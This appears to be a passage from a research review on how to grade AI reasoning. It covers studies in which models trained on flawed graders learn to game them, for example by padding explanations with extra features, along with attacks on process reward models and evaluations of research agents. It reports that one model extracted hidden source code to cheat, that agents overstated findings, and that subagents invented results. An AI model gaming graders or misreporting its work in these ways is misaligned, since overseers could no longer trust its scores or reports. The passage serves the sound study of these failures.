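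In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) try to explain why some exploitable errors spread and others die out. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each, and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. That share fell to 2.5% when the grader accepted a different wrong answer on each problem, but ended at 16%, with a wide margin of error, when it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64.

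This is because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so a wrong answer that earns a reward on one problem and fails on 63 others is discouraged far more than it is encouraged. This would fit Zhang's result, since the wrong programs that passed the weak tests were mostly specific to their tasks, whereas "Thought Process:" works on every question. Whether training increased an error that was accepted on many problems also depended on the learning rate, and Li and colleagues offer their explanation only as a hypothesis about larger models.

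### Training against a known truth

In most of these studies, nobody knows the true quality of the reasoning the model writes during training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can compute that quality. The model sees a request from an AI agent and has to explain why an access policy allows or blocks the request. Each request is described by ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the agent's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can determine exactly which features settle each decision.

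The decision is the answer, and the features the model cites are its reasoning, although they form a list and not a chain of steps. Precision P is the share of cited features that matter to the decision. Recall R is the share of the features in a minimal sufficient set that the model cites, using whichever such set it covers best. The true quality of an explanation is an F1 score, which combines P and R by the same formula that ProcessBench uses for its two rates, apart from penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

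If three features determine the decision and the model cites exactly those, it scores 1. If it cites eight features including those three, recall is still 1, but precision is 3/8 and the score drops to about 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made worse graders by removing or corrupting one part of this calculation at a time. Before training, they measured each grader's *selection error*, the chance that the grader prefers the worse of two explanations whose true quality differs, counting a tie as half an error. A perfect grader has a selection error of 0, and a coin flip has 0.5. Selection error can be calculated without training a model, using only sample explanations of known quality.

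Each grader was used to train a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps. Before training, the model's explanations had an average true quality of 0.731.

| Grader that supplied the reward | Selection error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.000 | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 (two runs) |
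| Sufficiency of the cited features | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |

(The judge's selection error comes from a separate audit on the training policies.)

The sufficiency grader checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. Adding features can never make a sufficient list insufficient, so the safest strategy for a model is to cite nearly everything. In the two runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. In the first run, the grader's score reached 0.940 on policies that the model had not trained on, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Recall doesn't penalize extra features either, and the model padded its explanations under that grade too. The explanations contained no more words than before, so a length check would have missed the padding.

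The decision-only grader is an answer grade. It could not tell good explanations from bad ones, because both came with the right decision, which is why its selection error is that of a coin flip. What happened in training follows from the method, which compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The model already made the right decision nearly every time. When every attempt in a group earns 1, none is above average and the update is zero, which happened in 137 of the 150 steps. In this run, the answer reward stopped changing the model rather than training it to write bad explanations. In a later replication, though, true quality fell by 0.094 in one such run while the reward stayed at the maximum, about the same drop as padding caused in that replication. Reasoning can therefore also drift when nothing in the reward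 depends on it.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm, although its scores were too high at first, averaging 0.884 for explanations that should have averaged 0.731. It ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and a training method that compares attempts with each other depends mostly on that order. Its task was also narrow, because it only identified which features an explanation cited and the exact program did the rest of the grading. The result is therefore weak evidence about judges that must themselves assess whether reasoning is sound, and it comes from a single run.

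Arunkumar and colleagues call a grader optimistic if it scores explanations above their true quality on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. With the same selection error and the same share of steps that gave a signal, optimistic graders did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. An optimistic grader tends to reward something the model can do more of, such as citing extra features. A pessimistic grader withholds reward from good work, which wastes training but gives the model nothing to exploit.

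The size of the damage depends on details that nobody has identified. In the original experiment, training on the sufficiency grader lowered quality by 0.218 relative to training on the exact score. In ten runs with different software, and in some cases a different model, the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, and it was more than twice its standard error in only seven. The team tested several explanations for the difference and found support for none of them. Optimistic graders again did more damage per unit of selection error, but the estimated ratio ranges from 1.0 to 10.5. These results come from one family of tasks, with models of at most about 4 billion parameters.

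On real access policies it had not seen, the padding model still cited almost every feature. It had the highest average F1 of all the models tested, because citing everything happens to score well on those policies, but its precision was tied for the lowest. An evaluator who looks only at the overall average can therefore miss gaming even when the measure is exact.

### What each reward leaves unmeasured, and what helps

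| Reward based on | What it leaves unmeasured | What models did |
|---|---|---|
| The final result | How the model reached it, and anything the check omits | Listed labels instead of finding the rule |
| The worst step | Whether the solution makes progress | Wrote one harmless sentence and stopped |
| A prediction of success | Whether the solution really succeeds | Wrote fluent, elaborate, wrong solutions |
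| The share of good steps | Whether each step is needed | Split simple operations into many steps |
| Whether the reasons suffice | Whether each reason is relevant | Cited nearly every feature |

An answer key would have stopped the failures in the second and third rows, since neither the empty solutions nor the elaborate ones were right. This is a reason to use a step grade alongside an answer grade, not in place of it. In Ye and colleagues' method, the PRM selects which solutions to learn from and the answer key sets the reward. A step grade protects less well against gaming of the answer grade, because adding it to the reward creates new loopholes, as the long, repetitive solutions in their simpler experiment showed.

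Developers can also repair a grader by training it on attacks. Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned the Qwen PRM on edits that had fooled it, then searched for new edits that would fool it on different problems. The share of problems with a successful edit fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the largest gain in score fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. Training on random attacks worked as well as training on attacks from their more elaborate search. The repaired PRM was better at ranking right solutions above wrong ones, but the remaining edits were all of kinds the team had thought to try.

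*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a second model to generate the attacks. The attacker rewrites a correct step to make it wrong and earns a reward if the PRM accepts it, while the PRM earns a reward for judging correctly. As the attacker improves, the PRM trains on subtler errors. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% accuracy on a MATH test when trained with this PRM as the reward, compared with 83.0% with the best rival PRM and 80.0% with answer rewards. These accuracy figures do not measure how well the PRM resists gaming. The PRM still missed solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, perhaps because the attacker rarely produced that mistake.

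Simple filters have done less well. Shihab and colleagues tried to detect their edited solutions by taking the lower of the PRM's score and a language model's score. This was the best of three methods, but it was only moderately good at separating edited from honest solutions, scoring 0.72 where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Researchers have also found that penalising models for what they write in their reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

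Audits before training have better support, at least for finding where problems will occur. In experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, three measurements together indicated which kind of failure would follow: the grader's selection error, its optimism, and how often every attempt received the same reward in a short trial. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained model and counted, for each task, how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This count correlated at 0.80 with the undeserved reward the model later received on that task.

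Moya and colleagues prove that no one can tell from the complete record of a training run, including every response and score, whether the grader is accepting wrong answers. The record would look the same if all the accepted answers had been right. Finding out requires information from outside the record, such as people's checks of a sample of the accepted responses. In a test with a language model whose reward was rising while its correctness fell, Moya and colleagues used such checks to adjust the training, and correctness rose again.

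## Studies of how AI agents do science

In mathematics, an evaluator can usually check a result against something outside the model's record, such as an answer key, a proof checker or an expert who works through the argument. A scientist with a new result often has no such check. If a chemist asks an AI agent to identify an unknown compound, there is no known answer to compare with the agent's, and repeating the work may take months. The chemist has to judge the result partly by the agent's method: what it measured, which explanations it considered, and whether it revised its conclusion when a measurement contradicted it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question research agents raise for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the agents' ideas.

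Peer review, the usual check on new research, is noisy. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those accepted.

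### Eight domains and 25,000 runs

DENDRAL, one of the first AI systems to produce a scientific result, worked out molecular structures from mass spectra in the 1960s. It followed explicit rules, so a chemist could inspect every inference. Ríos-García and colleagues tested agents built on language models in eight domains to see whether they reason with similar discipline.

Four of the domains are workflows, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope, where the route to the answer is known and the agent has to follow it correctly. Three others require the agent to form and test hypotheses: working out a molecule from its spectra, identifying the ions in a solution, and inferring a hidden network of resistors. Planning the synthesis of a chemical falls in between. In the ion task, the agent can add reagents, run flame tests, measure pH and centrifuge precipitates in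 a simulated laboratory. The sample is limited, so a wasted experiment leaves less for later ones. The hardest version has 15 or more candidate ions, some of which react alike.

The team ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in total. It tested each model in two *scaffolds*, the software that formats prompts, passes on tool calls and returns the results. The best combinations of model and scaffold scored close to perfect on workflows with detailed guidance, but none reached 60% on the broadest versions of the ion and spectra tasks.

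The researchers then turned a sample of the traces into graphs, with the labelled steps as nodes and the links between them as arrows, and searched the graphs for patterns of good and bad inquiry. An agent that proposes, tests and revises an explanation produces a loop, while one that calls a series of tools without revisiting earlier steps produces a line.

| Pattern in the trace | Share of traces |
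|---|---|
| No belief is ever updated | 71% |
| Evidence is gathered but not used | 68% |
| A hypothesis grows out of evidence | 65% |
| A hypothesis is never tested | 53% |
| A refutation leads to a revised belief | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

In one run, an agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, but guessed without consulting the list. In another, the agent proposed a structure that would produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the structure anyway.

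Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agents carry out scientific workflows without reasoning scientifically, that grading outcomes cannot detect this, and that better scaffolds alone cannot fix it. They want developers to make the reasoning itself a training target.

### Does poor method explain the failures?

The examples are real failures of reasoning that a score for the final answer would not have revealed. But such failures may not determine which agents succeed. Evidence went unused in 82% of traces from workflow domains, where the agents succeeded most often, compared with 66% in synthesis planning and 60% in the hypothesis-driven domains. The rate may be higher in workflow domains because much of what a workflow tool returns, such as confirmation that a file has converted properly, needs no response.

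The three models' success rates differed widely, but the structure of their reasoning hardly did. Stronger models stated more hypotheses and gathered more evidence, yet connected them in much the same way. That structure therefore cannot explain why one model succeeds where another fails, though it might still explain why all three struggle with hypothesis-driven tasks. The main results do not include a direct test, which would compare runs of the same model on the same task to see whether those that ignore evidence fail more often.

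What did predict success was a measure of *reasoning ability*, which the team estimated from short questions written for each domain. The estimate uses item response theory, a method from educational testing:

P(right answer) = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how well the question separates more able models from less able ones. The function σ converts the result into a probability. The researchers used these abilities in a second statistical model to predict task success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance this second model explained, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

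The paper's abstract attributes the 41.4% to the base model, meaning the language model without its scaffold. The body attributes it to measured reasoning ability, which is narrower because the base model also contributes knowledge, estimated separately in the analysis. The ability score came from 20 to 25 short questions per domain, each marked right or wrong. The best predictor of success was therefore an answer grade, even though the study argues against relying on outcomes. Because the questions came from the same domains as the tasks, this does not show that answer grades predict success on unfamiliar problems.

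The 1.5% figure for the scaffold is also weak evidence that scaffolds cannot help, because the two scaffolds differed mainly in how the agent wrote its tool calls. A scaffold that made a second model challenge each conclusion might matter more, but the experiment did not test one.

The team tested a stronger kind of help by replaying part of an earlier run before letting the agent continue. In workflow domains, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. In synthesis planning and the ion and spectra tasks, the rate rose only when the agent received nearly the whole successful run. According to the abstract, the faulty reasoning patterns persist even with this help, but the experiment didn't measure those patterns. It measured success, which improved.

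The labels are also open to doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled all the traces, including its own. On a sample of 25, people agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the model 95.7% of the time. The agreement with the model is high partly because an expert had revised the labelling instructions until the labels matched the expert's own reading.

Small labelling errors can also have a large effect on the patterns, because unused evidence appears in the graph as a missing arrow. Suppose an agent gathers 20 pieces of evidence and uses them all, but the labeller overlooks 5% of the connections. If one unused piece is enough to count against a trace, the chance that this perfect trace is marked as ignoring evidence is

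1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The real error rate for connections could be higher or lower, so 68% may be about right or much too high. The main analysis gives no rates for human chemists, who presumably leave some measurements unused too.

The three models in the study were old by late 2026. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Their reasoning graphs were similar, which is a reason to suspect that newer models share the same habits, but newer models would still need to be tested.

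### Successes that do not repeat

Ríos-García and colleagues also ran each task 15 times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and calculated Pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. For the ion and spectra tasks, Pass^k fell below 0.05 by four to six attempts.

An agent does not have to be very bad to produce this result. If it solves each task half the time, its Pass^5 is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. An agent that always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest would have the same average success rate, but its Pass^k would stay at 0.5 however large k is. Pass^k therefore gives information about how failures are spread across tasks that the average success rate does not. Each task the agent always solves contributes 1 to the average that makes up Pass^k, so if Pass^k is below 0.05, the agent always solves fewer than one task in 20.

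Pass^k is still an outcome measure. A careful experimenter with ambiguous samples could succeed as often on each task as an agent that guesses, and would then have the same Pass^k. The steep fall is good evidence against relying on a single run by these agents, but it does not show that poor reasoning is the cause.

### Do logged errors mean bad method?

*OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) contains records of newer models working on 124 tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and scientific literature. Three leading models had similar success rates but very different numbers of logged errors.

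| Model | Success | Logged errors per run | Revisions per run | Tool calls that ran Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.6% | 0.08 | 0.4 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.3% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 97% |

A logged error is a step in which a tool failed, for instance because a program crashed or a request timed out. Bansal and Balaji take the thirtyfold gap in these errors between Claude and GPT-5.4 as a difference in process quality that a success rate hides, but the two models also used different mixes of tools. Claude worked almost entirely by writing and running code, which often crashes before it works. GPT-5.4 made more use of web search, which this study simulated by having the model supply the results from its own knowledge. The error count therefore includes crashes that the agent noticed and fixed, which do no harm to the conclusion,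 but misses wrongly recalled search results, which could ruin it.

A worse problem is that a separate count of "reasoning errors" includes only errors the agent noticed, because a program detected them by looking for phrases such as "mistake" and "let me correct". Ríos-García and colleagues would instead credit an agent for correcting itself, because it revised a belief.

The outcome measure is no more reliable than the process measure. Language models judged whether runs succeeded, and only the easy tasks had a reference answer. An easy task could be as simple as looking up the molecular weight of aspirin. A hard task might be to propose a new use for an existing drug, and a judge can assess only whether such a proposal sounds reasonable. Half of all runs took two steps or fewer.

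Bansal and Balaji also tried to predict success from features of the run, including the number of errors, revisions and tool calls. None of their five methods did better than always guessing the more common result. The test is hard to interpret because the more common result made up 69% of its cases, while 87% of all judged runs succeeded. Still, the data provide no evidence that a run with fewer logged errors is more likely to be right.

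An agent can also follow an approved method closely and still fail. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, wrote checklists of required steps for 20 general research questions and had a language model tick off the steps each agent took. One question was how many points Formula One drivers over 28 scored in total in a particular race. GPT-4.1-mini got 97 out of 100 for following the process but made a mistake about the drivers and gave the wrong total. GPT-4.1 scored 84, losing marks for adding up the points without a calculator, but gave the right answer.

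### What agents did and what they reported

Logs are more clearly useful for checking an agent's account of its own work. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied four faults that a finished paper can hide: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing a metric, and running many versions but reporting only the best. They found several of these in two open-source systems that carry out research and write it up. The faults were far easier to detect with the logs and code than with the paper alone, and they recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code along with the paper.

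An outcome score can also need a check of how the model reached its answer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, and its result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and anyone who looked only at the score would have credited it with solving the task.

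*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this checking without a reference answer. A language model extracts actions, such as launching an experiment, and statements, such as a prediction, from an agent's record. Every extract has to quote the record, and a program discards any quotation it cannot find there. The language model then decides, by a majority of three votes, which experiments bear on which statements. A statement counts as supported only if the evidence came from an action the agent actually executed, so merely writing that it tested an idea does not count.

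Most of the scores are the share of opportunities the agent took. In one run, the agent launched 62 experiments, and for 30 of them it read the result, judged it, and did not later withdraw the judgement. Its *experiment yield* was 30/62, or 0.48.

Shi and colleagues scored 119 existing runs from three benchmarks. In one, agents try to beat a speed record for training a small language model, and in another they improve chip designs. Both of these benchmarks logged the true results of many experiments, so the researchers could compare them with the agents' own verdicts.

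| Agent's verdict on its experiment | Truly the best so far, speed record | Truly the best so far, chip design |
|---|---|---|
| An improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No verdict stated | 3% | 31% |

In the speed-record task, the agent's verdicts were somewhat informative, but about five in six claimed improvements were not real, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on a gain that did not exist. In chip design, experiments that the agent called improvements did no better than those it said nothing about. Running the same configuration twice changed the result by more than most new ideas did, and the agents mistook this noise for progress. The test of an improvement is strict, since an agent may have meant only that a version beat the one before it, but an agent looking for a record needs to know whether it has beaten its own best.

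Shi and colleagues compared their cheating detector with published human rulings for one benchmark, in which agents train small language models. The benchmark's auditors had found 11 runs that used test questions as training data or used a forbidden model. The detector flagged 23 of the 91 runs, including 10 of those 11. The other 13 may include both false alarms and offences outside the scope of the audit, such as repeating an experiment with different random seeds and keeping the best result.

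The method also depends on what the agent writes down. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 on the quality of its experiments, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.5. Shi and colleagues explain that models whose records omit their reasoning score low on this measure, because it credits only experiments that bear on something the agent wrote. Nobody can tell from the record alone whether an agent left out its reasoning or didn't do any.

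Their results differ from those of Ríos-García and colleagues, who had found little difference in how models reason, though the earlier study used older models and measured different features. Across six measures of working style, the choice of model explained a median of 43% of the variation between runs and the task explained 7%. GPT-5.5 stated 43% of its propositions before running the first experiment that tested them, while the two Claude models did so for 2% or 3%. Both teams found that agents changed how they worked very little from task to task.

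Runs that tested more new ideas in their second half tended to rank higher, with a correlation of 0.53. But the researchers picked this process measure because it separated good runs from bad ones most strongly, and choosing a measure this way tends to exaggerate its importance. When the same model attempted the same task twice, the better run had tested more new ideas in its second half in 11 of 16 pairs, and chance alone would produce 11 or more about one time in ten.

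### Newer models on research problems

Three tests from 2026 gave newer models research problems with room for original work and scored them on different things. Kirgis and colleagues asked agents to write conference papers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents try to invent a training method. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments.

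| Test | What determines the grade | Who or what grades it |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | The report | Researchers who had studied the same question |
| Owen and Bye | The outcome: how much the new method improves a model | Comparison with a human-designed method |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | The outcome, relative to the computing time used | A scoring program and the best human attempt |

Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6 and gave one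 a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The team also read the logs, a form of process evaluation that helped to explain the grades. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing finished documents. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and moved on to less ambitious ones. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "proof by example".

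These failures would be hard to catch with the patterns that Ríos-García and colleagues looked for. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and dropped them when the evidence went against them, which would look like refutation followed by revision on a graph. But the tests were too weak to refute anything, and a grader has to understand the subject well enough to say what a convincing experiment would be in order to recognize that.

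Over about fifteen rounds, a reviewing agent never recommended accepting either paper, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The writing agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Because both papers were bad, the test cannot show whether the reviewing agent would have recognised a good one.

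However, Kirgis et al. found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers, although 7 of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick results. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

The study covered only two questions, so it gives little indication of how often agents would fail at other research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions themselves, which could have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews and repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The repeat failed in much the same ways.

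The agents' reports were less reliable in Epoch AI's test. Agents tried to find a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the paper that introduced it. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, the best attempt by recent leading models achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and the agents' write-ups overstated their findings. In their subtitle, Owen and Bye answer the question of whether AI can automate this research with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". An evaluator who graded only the write-ups would have rated the agents too highly, but measuring the improvement revealed the exaggeration without anyone having to judge the reasoning.

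*TasteVal* gave a much more favourable result. In its eight AI research tasks, the model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, implements and runs them. Each attempt has up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. Their main measure is

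compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the tasks, but leaving that task out for the expert as well hardly changed the result.

The records show that strong results did not require a method that was better in every respect. The best human experts first measured how much a result varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than experts at deciding whether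 a result is significant.

Such habits do less harm in *TasteVal* than they would in much other research, because its tasks have quick, precise scoring. A model that misjudges one result soon gets another score that can correct the mistake. In the speed-record task that Shi and colleagues studied, however, the noise was larger than most improvements, and the same kind of mistake led agents to pursue unproductive ideas.

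Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric in four tasks to test how much the models depended on clear feedback. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the metric visible, so the lower figures also understate how well the models would compare with people under equal conditions.

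A separate model classified 540 model submissions for originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most adjusted or combined known methods. None of the experts' submissions had a new component either: 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined known parts, and 8% changed the structure of a known recipe. The result is therefore weak evidence of a human advantage. A task that gives good scores to well-chosen combinations of existing ideas cannot show whether an agent could have come up with a new one.

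Tests on everyday work still give less favourable results, even for the newest models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities.

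## Whether good steps or good answers predict performance on unfamiliar problems

An evaluator can use a system's grades on familiar problems to judge how it will handle an unfamiliar one, but this works only if those grades predict behaviour on new problems. Alternatively, the evaluator can wait for the system's solution to the new problem and grade that, which requires a grader that is still accurate on unfamiliar material.

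If the scores from a process reward model (PRM) stop predicting success on harder problems, either the evaluated model's good reasoning habits have failed to carry over or the PRM no longer detects them. Most experiments don't separate these explanations. Doing so requires a task whose steps can be graded without error.

### A task where a program checks every step

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, which generates artificial grade-school math problems and records which quantities each answer depends on. In one problem, each manatee in a salt marsh has 18 ilea (part of the gut) and as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh. The marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. The task is to find the total number of organs in the marsh, keeping only the remainder after division by 23 at each step. The marsh has 18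 + 3 = 21 manatees, each with 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16. The total is 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

A program compares every trace with the record. It fails a trace if a step uses something undefined, reads the wrong inputs or gets the arithmetic wrong, or if the trace doesn't end with the quantity asked for. A trace that added 18 ilea to 21 manatees, when it should have added them to 21 salivary glands, would fail even though it reached the right number. The program is as accurate on long problems as on short ones, so any difference in results between them comes from the model.

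The team trained a model with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on problems that need up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and had no unnecessary steps. The team then tested the model on longer problems, using 4,096 at each length. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Operations needed | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Traces that are valid | Invalid traces that reach the right answer |
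|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (familiar) | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99% | 41% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 80% | 32% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 42% | 32% |

Both grades were close to perfect at 15 operations and did not predict the fall at 23. A second run of the same training recipe scored slightly higher than the first at 15 operations (99.1%) but about ten points lower at 23 (47.3%).

The table also shows why a right answer became weaker evidence of valid steps. In the formula for P(sound | right), s (the share of sound solutions) fell by almost half between 20 and 23 operations, while g (the chance that an unsound solution reaches the right answer) hardly changed.

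The task partly explains why g is so high, at about a third. There are only 23 possible values, so chance matches are common, and multiplying by zero erases any earlier mistake. At 23 operations, 750 right answers had invalid traces. In 234 of these, the wrong input or its result happened to match the correct value, and in 119 a wrong value was later multiplied by zero. The program could not parse another 352. Such luck should be rarer in ordinary arithmetic, so the 31.6% is not a guide to other tasks, though the fall in s is likely to be more general.

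Checking the steps of the new solution was much more useful than extrapolating from earlier solutions. At 23 operations, 94% of answers with valid traces were right, compared with 32% of those with invalid traces. Accepting only answers with valid traces would keep 42% of all answers and raise accuracy from 58% to 94%, but would discard almost a third of the right answers. This requires a checker with access to the structure of the problem. About half of the invalid traces behind right answers at this length had no fault in form or arithmetic, so a grader that checked only for those faults would have passed them.

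### Models that never write a valid trace

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on spoiled traces. For one model, they paired each problem with a trace from a different problem. For others, they scrambled the words in only the first part of each trace. These models learned to write traces spoiled in the same ways, and none of those traces passed the check.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
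|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From a different problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model with swapped traces scored 82% on familiar lengths mainly because most of those problems are short. It solved nearly all the problems with up to four operations but only a fifth of those with 15. On longer problems it did little better than the score of about 15% that a program would get by always answering zero. The model trained without traces did slightly better at every length, so the swapped traces seem to have contributed nothing.

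The lightly scrambled traces did no measurable harm. The two-point lead at 23 operations is much smaller than the difference between two runs of the same recipe. The validity score of zero is partly due to the all-or-nothing check, which fails a whole trace if its opening is scrambled. A grader that scored each step separately might have passed most of the remaining steps. But more heavily scrambled traces also helped. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model without traces.

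On familiar problems, the lightly scrambled model and the swapped model would both have scored zero on a validity check, although the lightly scrambled model later scored 60% on the hardest problems and the swapped model 17%. Accuracy on the longest familiar problems put the five models in almost the right order, but average accuracy on all familiar problems made the swapped model look far better than it was. An evaluator with only an answer key can learn a lot by checking how quickly accuracy falls as problems get harder.

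However, the experiment doesn't compare the two grades fairly, because the researchers deliberately broke the usual link between valid steps and useful ones. Ordinary training doesn't encourage a model to scramble the opening of its solutions. The experiment does show that a record of valid steps is neither sufficient nor necessary for success. The model trained on valid traces failed on many longer problems, and the lightly scrambled model did just as well without such a record.

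A process measure can also be specific to the test that produced it. Models trained on iGSM computed only the quantities a question needed, and its creators took this as evidence of planning. But the answer to every training question was the last quantity in the chain, so a model that always works towards the end of the chain will look as if it plans. Puduppully and colleagues asked about a different quantity in the same problems. The share of right answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant sentences. Nearly all the extra steps belonged to the chain for the original question. Still, more than 90% of the right answers had no unnecessary steps, so the model had learned more than a fixed route.

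Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly from small models and artificial arithmetic problems to leading systems. Nobody can run the same test on those systems' ordinary work, because no program can check free-form reasoning that exactly.

### Forecasting one benchmark from another

With larger models, researchers can compare how well different grades on one benchmark predict results on another. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, proposed a process measure that they expected to transfer well. It takes four steps:

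1. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem.
2. A program rates the model's confidence in each solution as the average probability of its least likely tokens, those in the bottom 10%.
3. The program pools all the solutions to a benchmark and keeps the 10% with the highest confidence.
4. GPT-4o-mini marks a sample of these from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality.

The score is the average of (mark − 1) / 4 across all marks, so marks of 5, 5, 5 and 3 give 0.875. "Faithfulness" here means that the reasoning is internally consistent, not that it matches the computation inside the network. The judge also receives the correct answer, which can bias its step grades towards the answer grade.

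Pathak and colleagues scored nine open models on six benchmarks. On a set of MATH problems, two models with the same accuracy, 63.6%, differed by 16.5 points out of 100 on the Filtered Reasoning Score (FRS). Models with a higher FRS on one benchmark also tended to do better on the others. The team concludes that FRS captures transferable reasoning ability, but does not report how well accuracy transfers. The first two rows of this table make that comparison using figures from the paper's appendix. The numbers are average rank correlations across pairs of different benchmarks.

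| Grade on one benchmark | Correlation with accuracy on another | Correlation with reasoning score on another |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Reasoning score, all solutions | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Filtered Reasoning Score | 0.42 | 0.40 |

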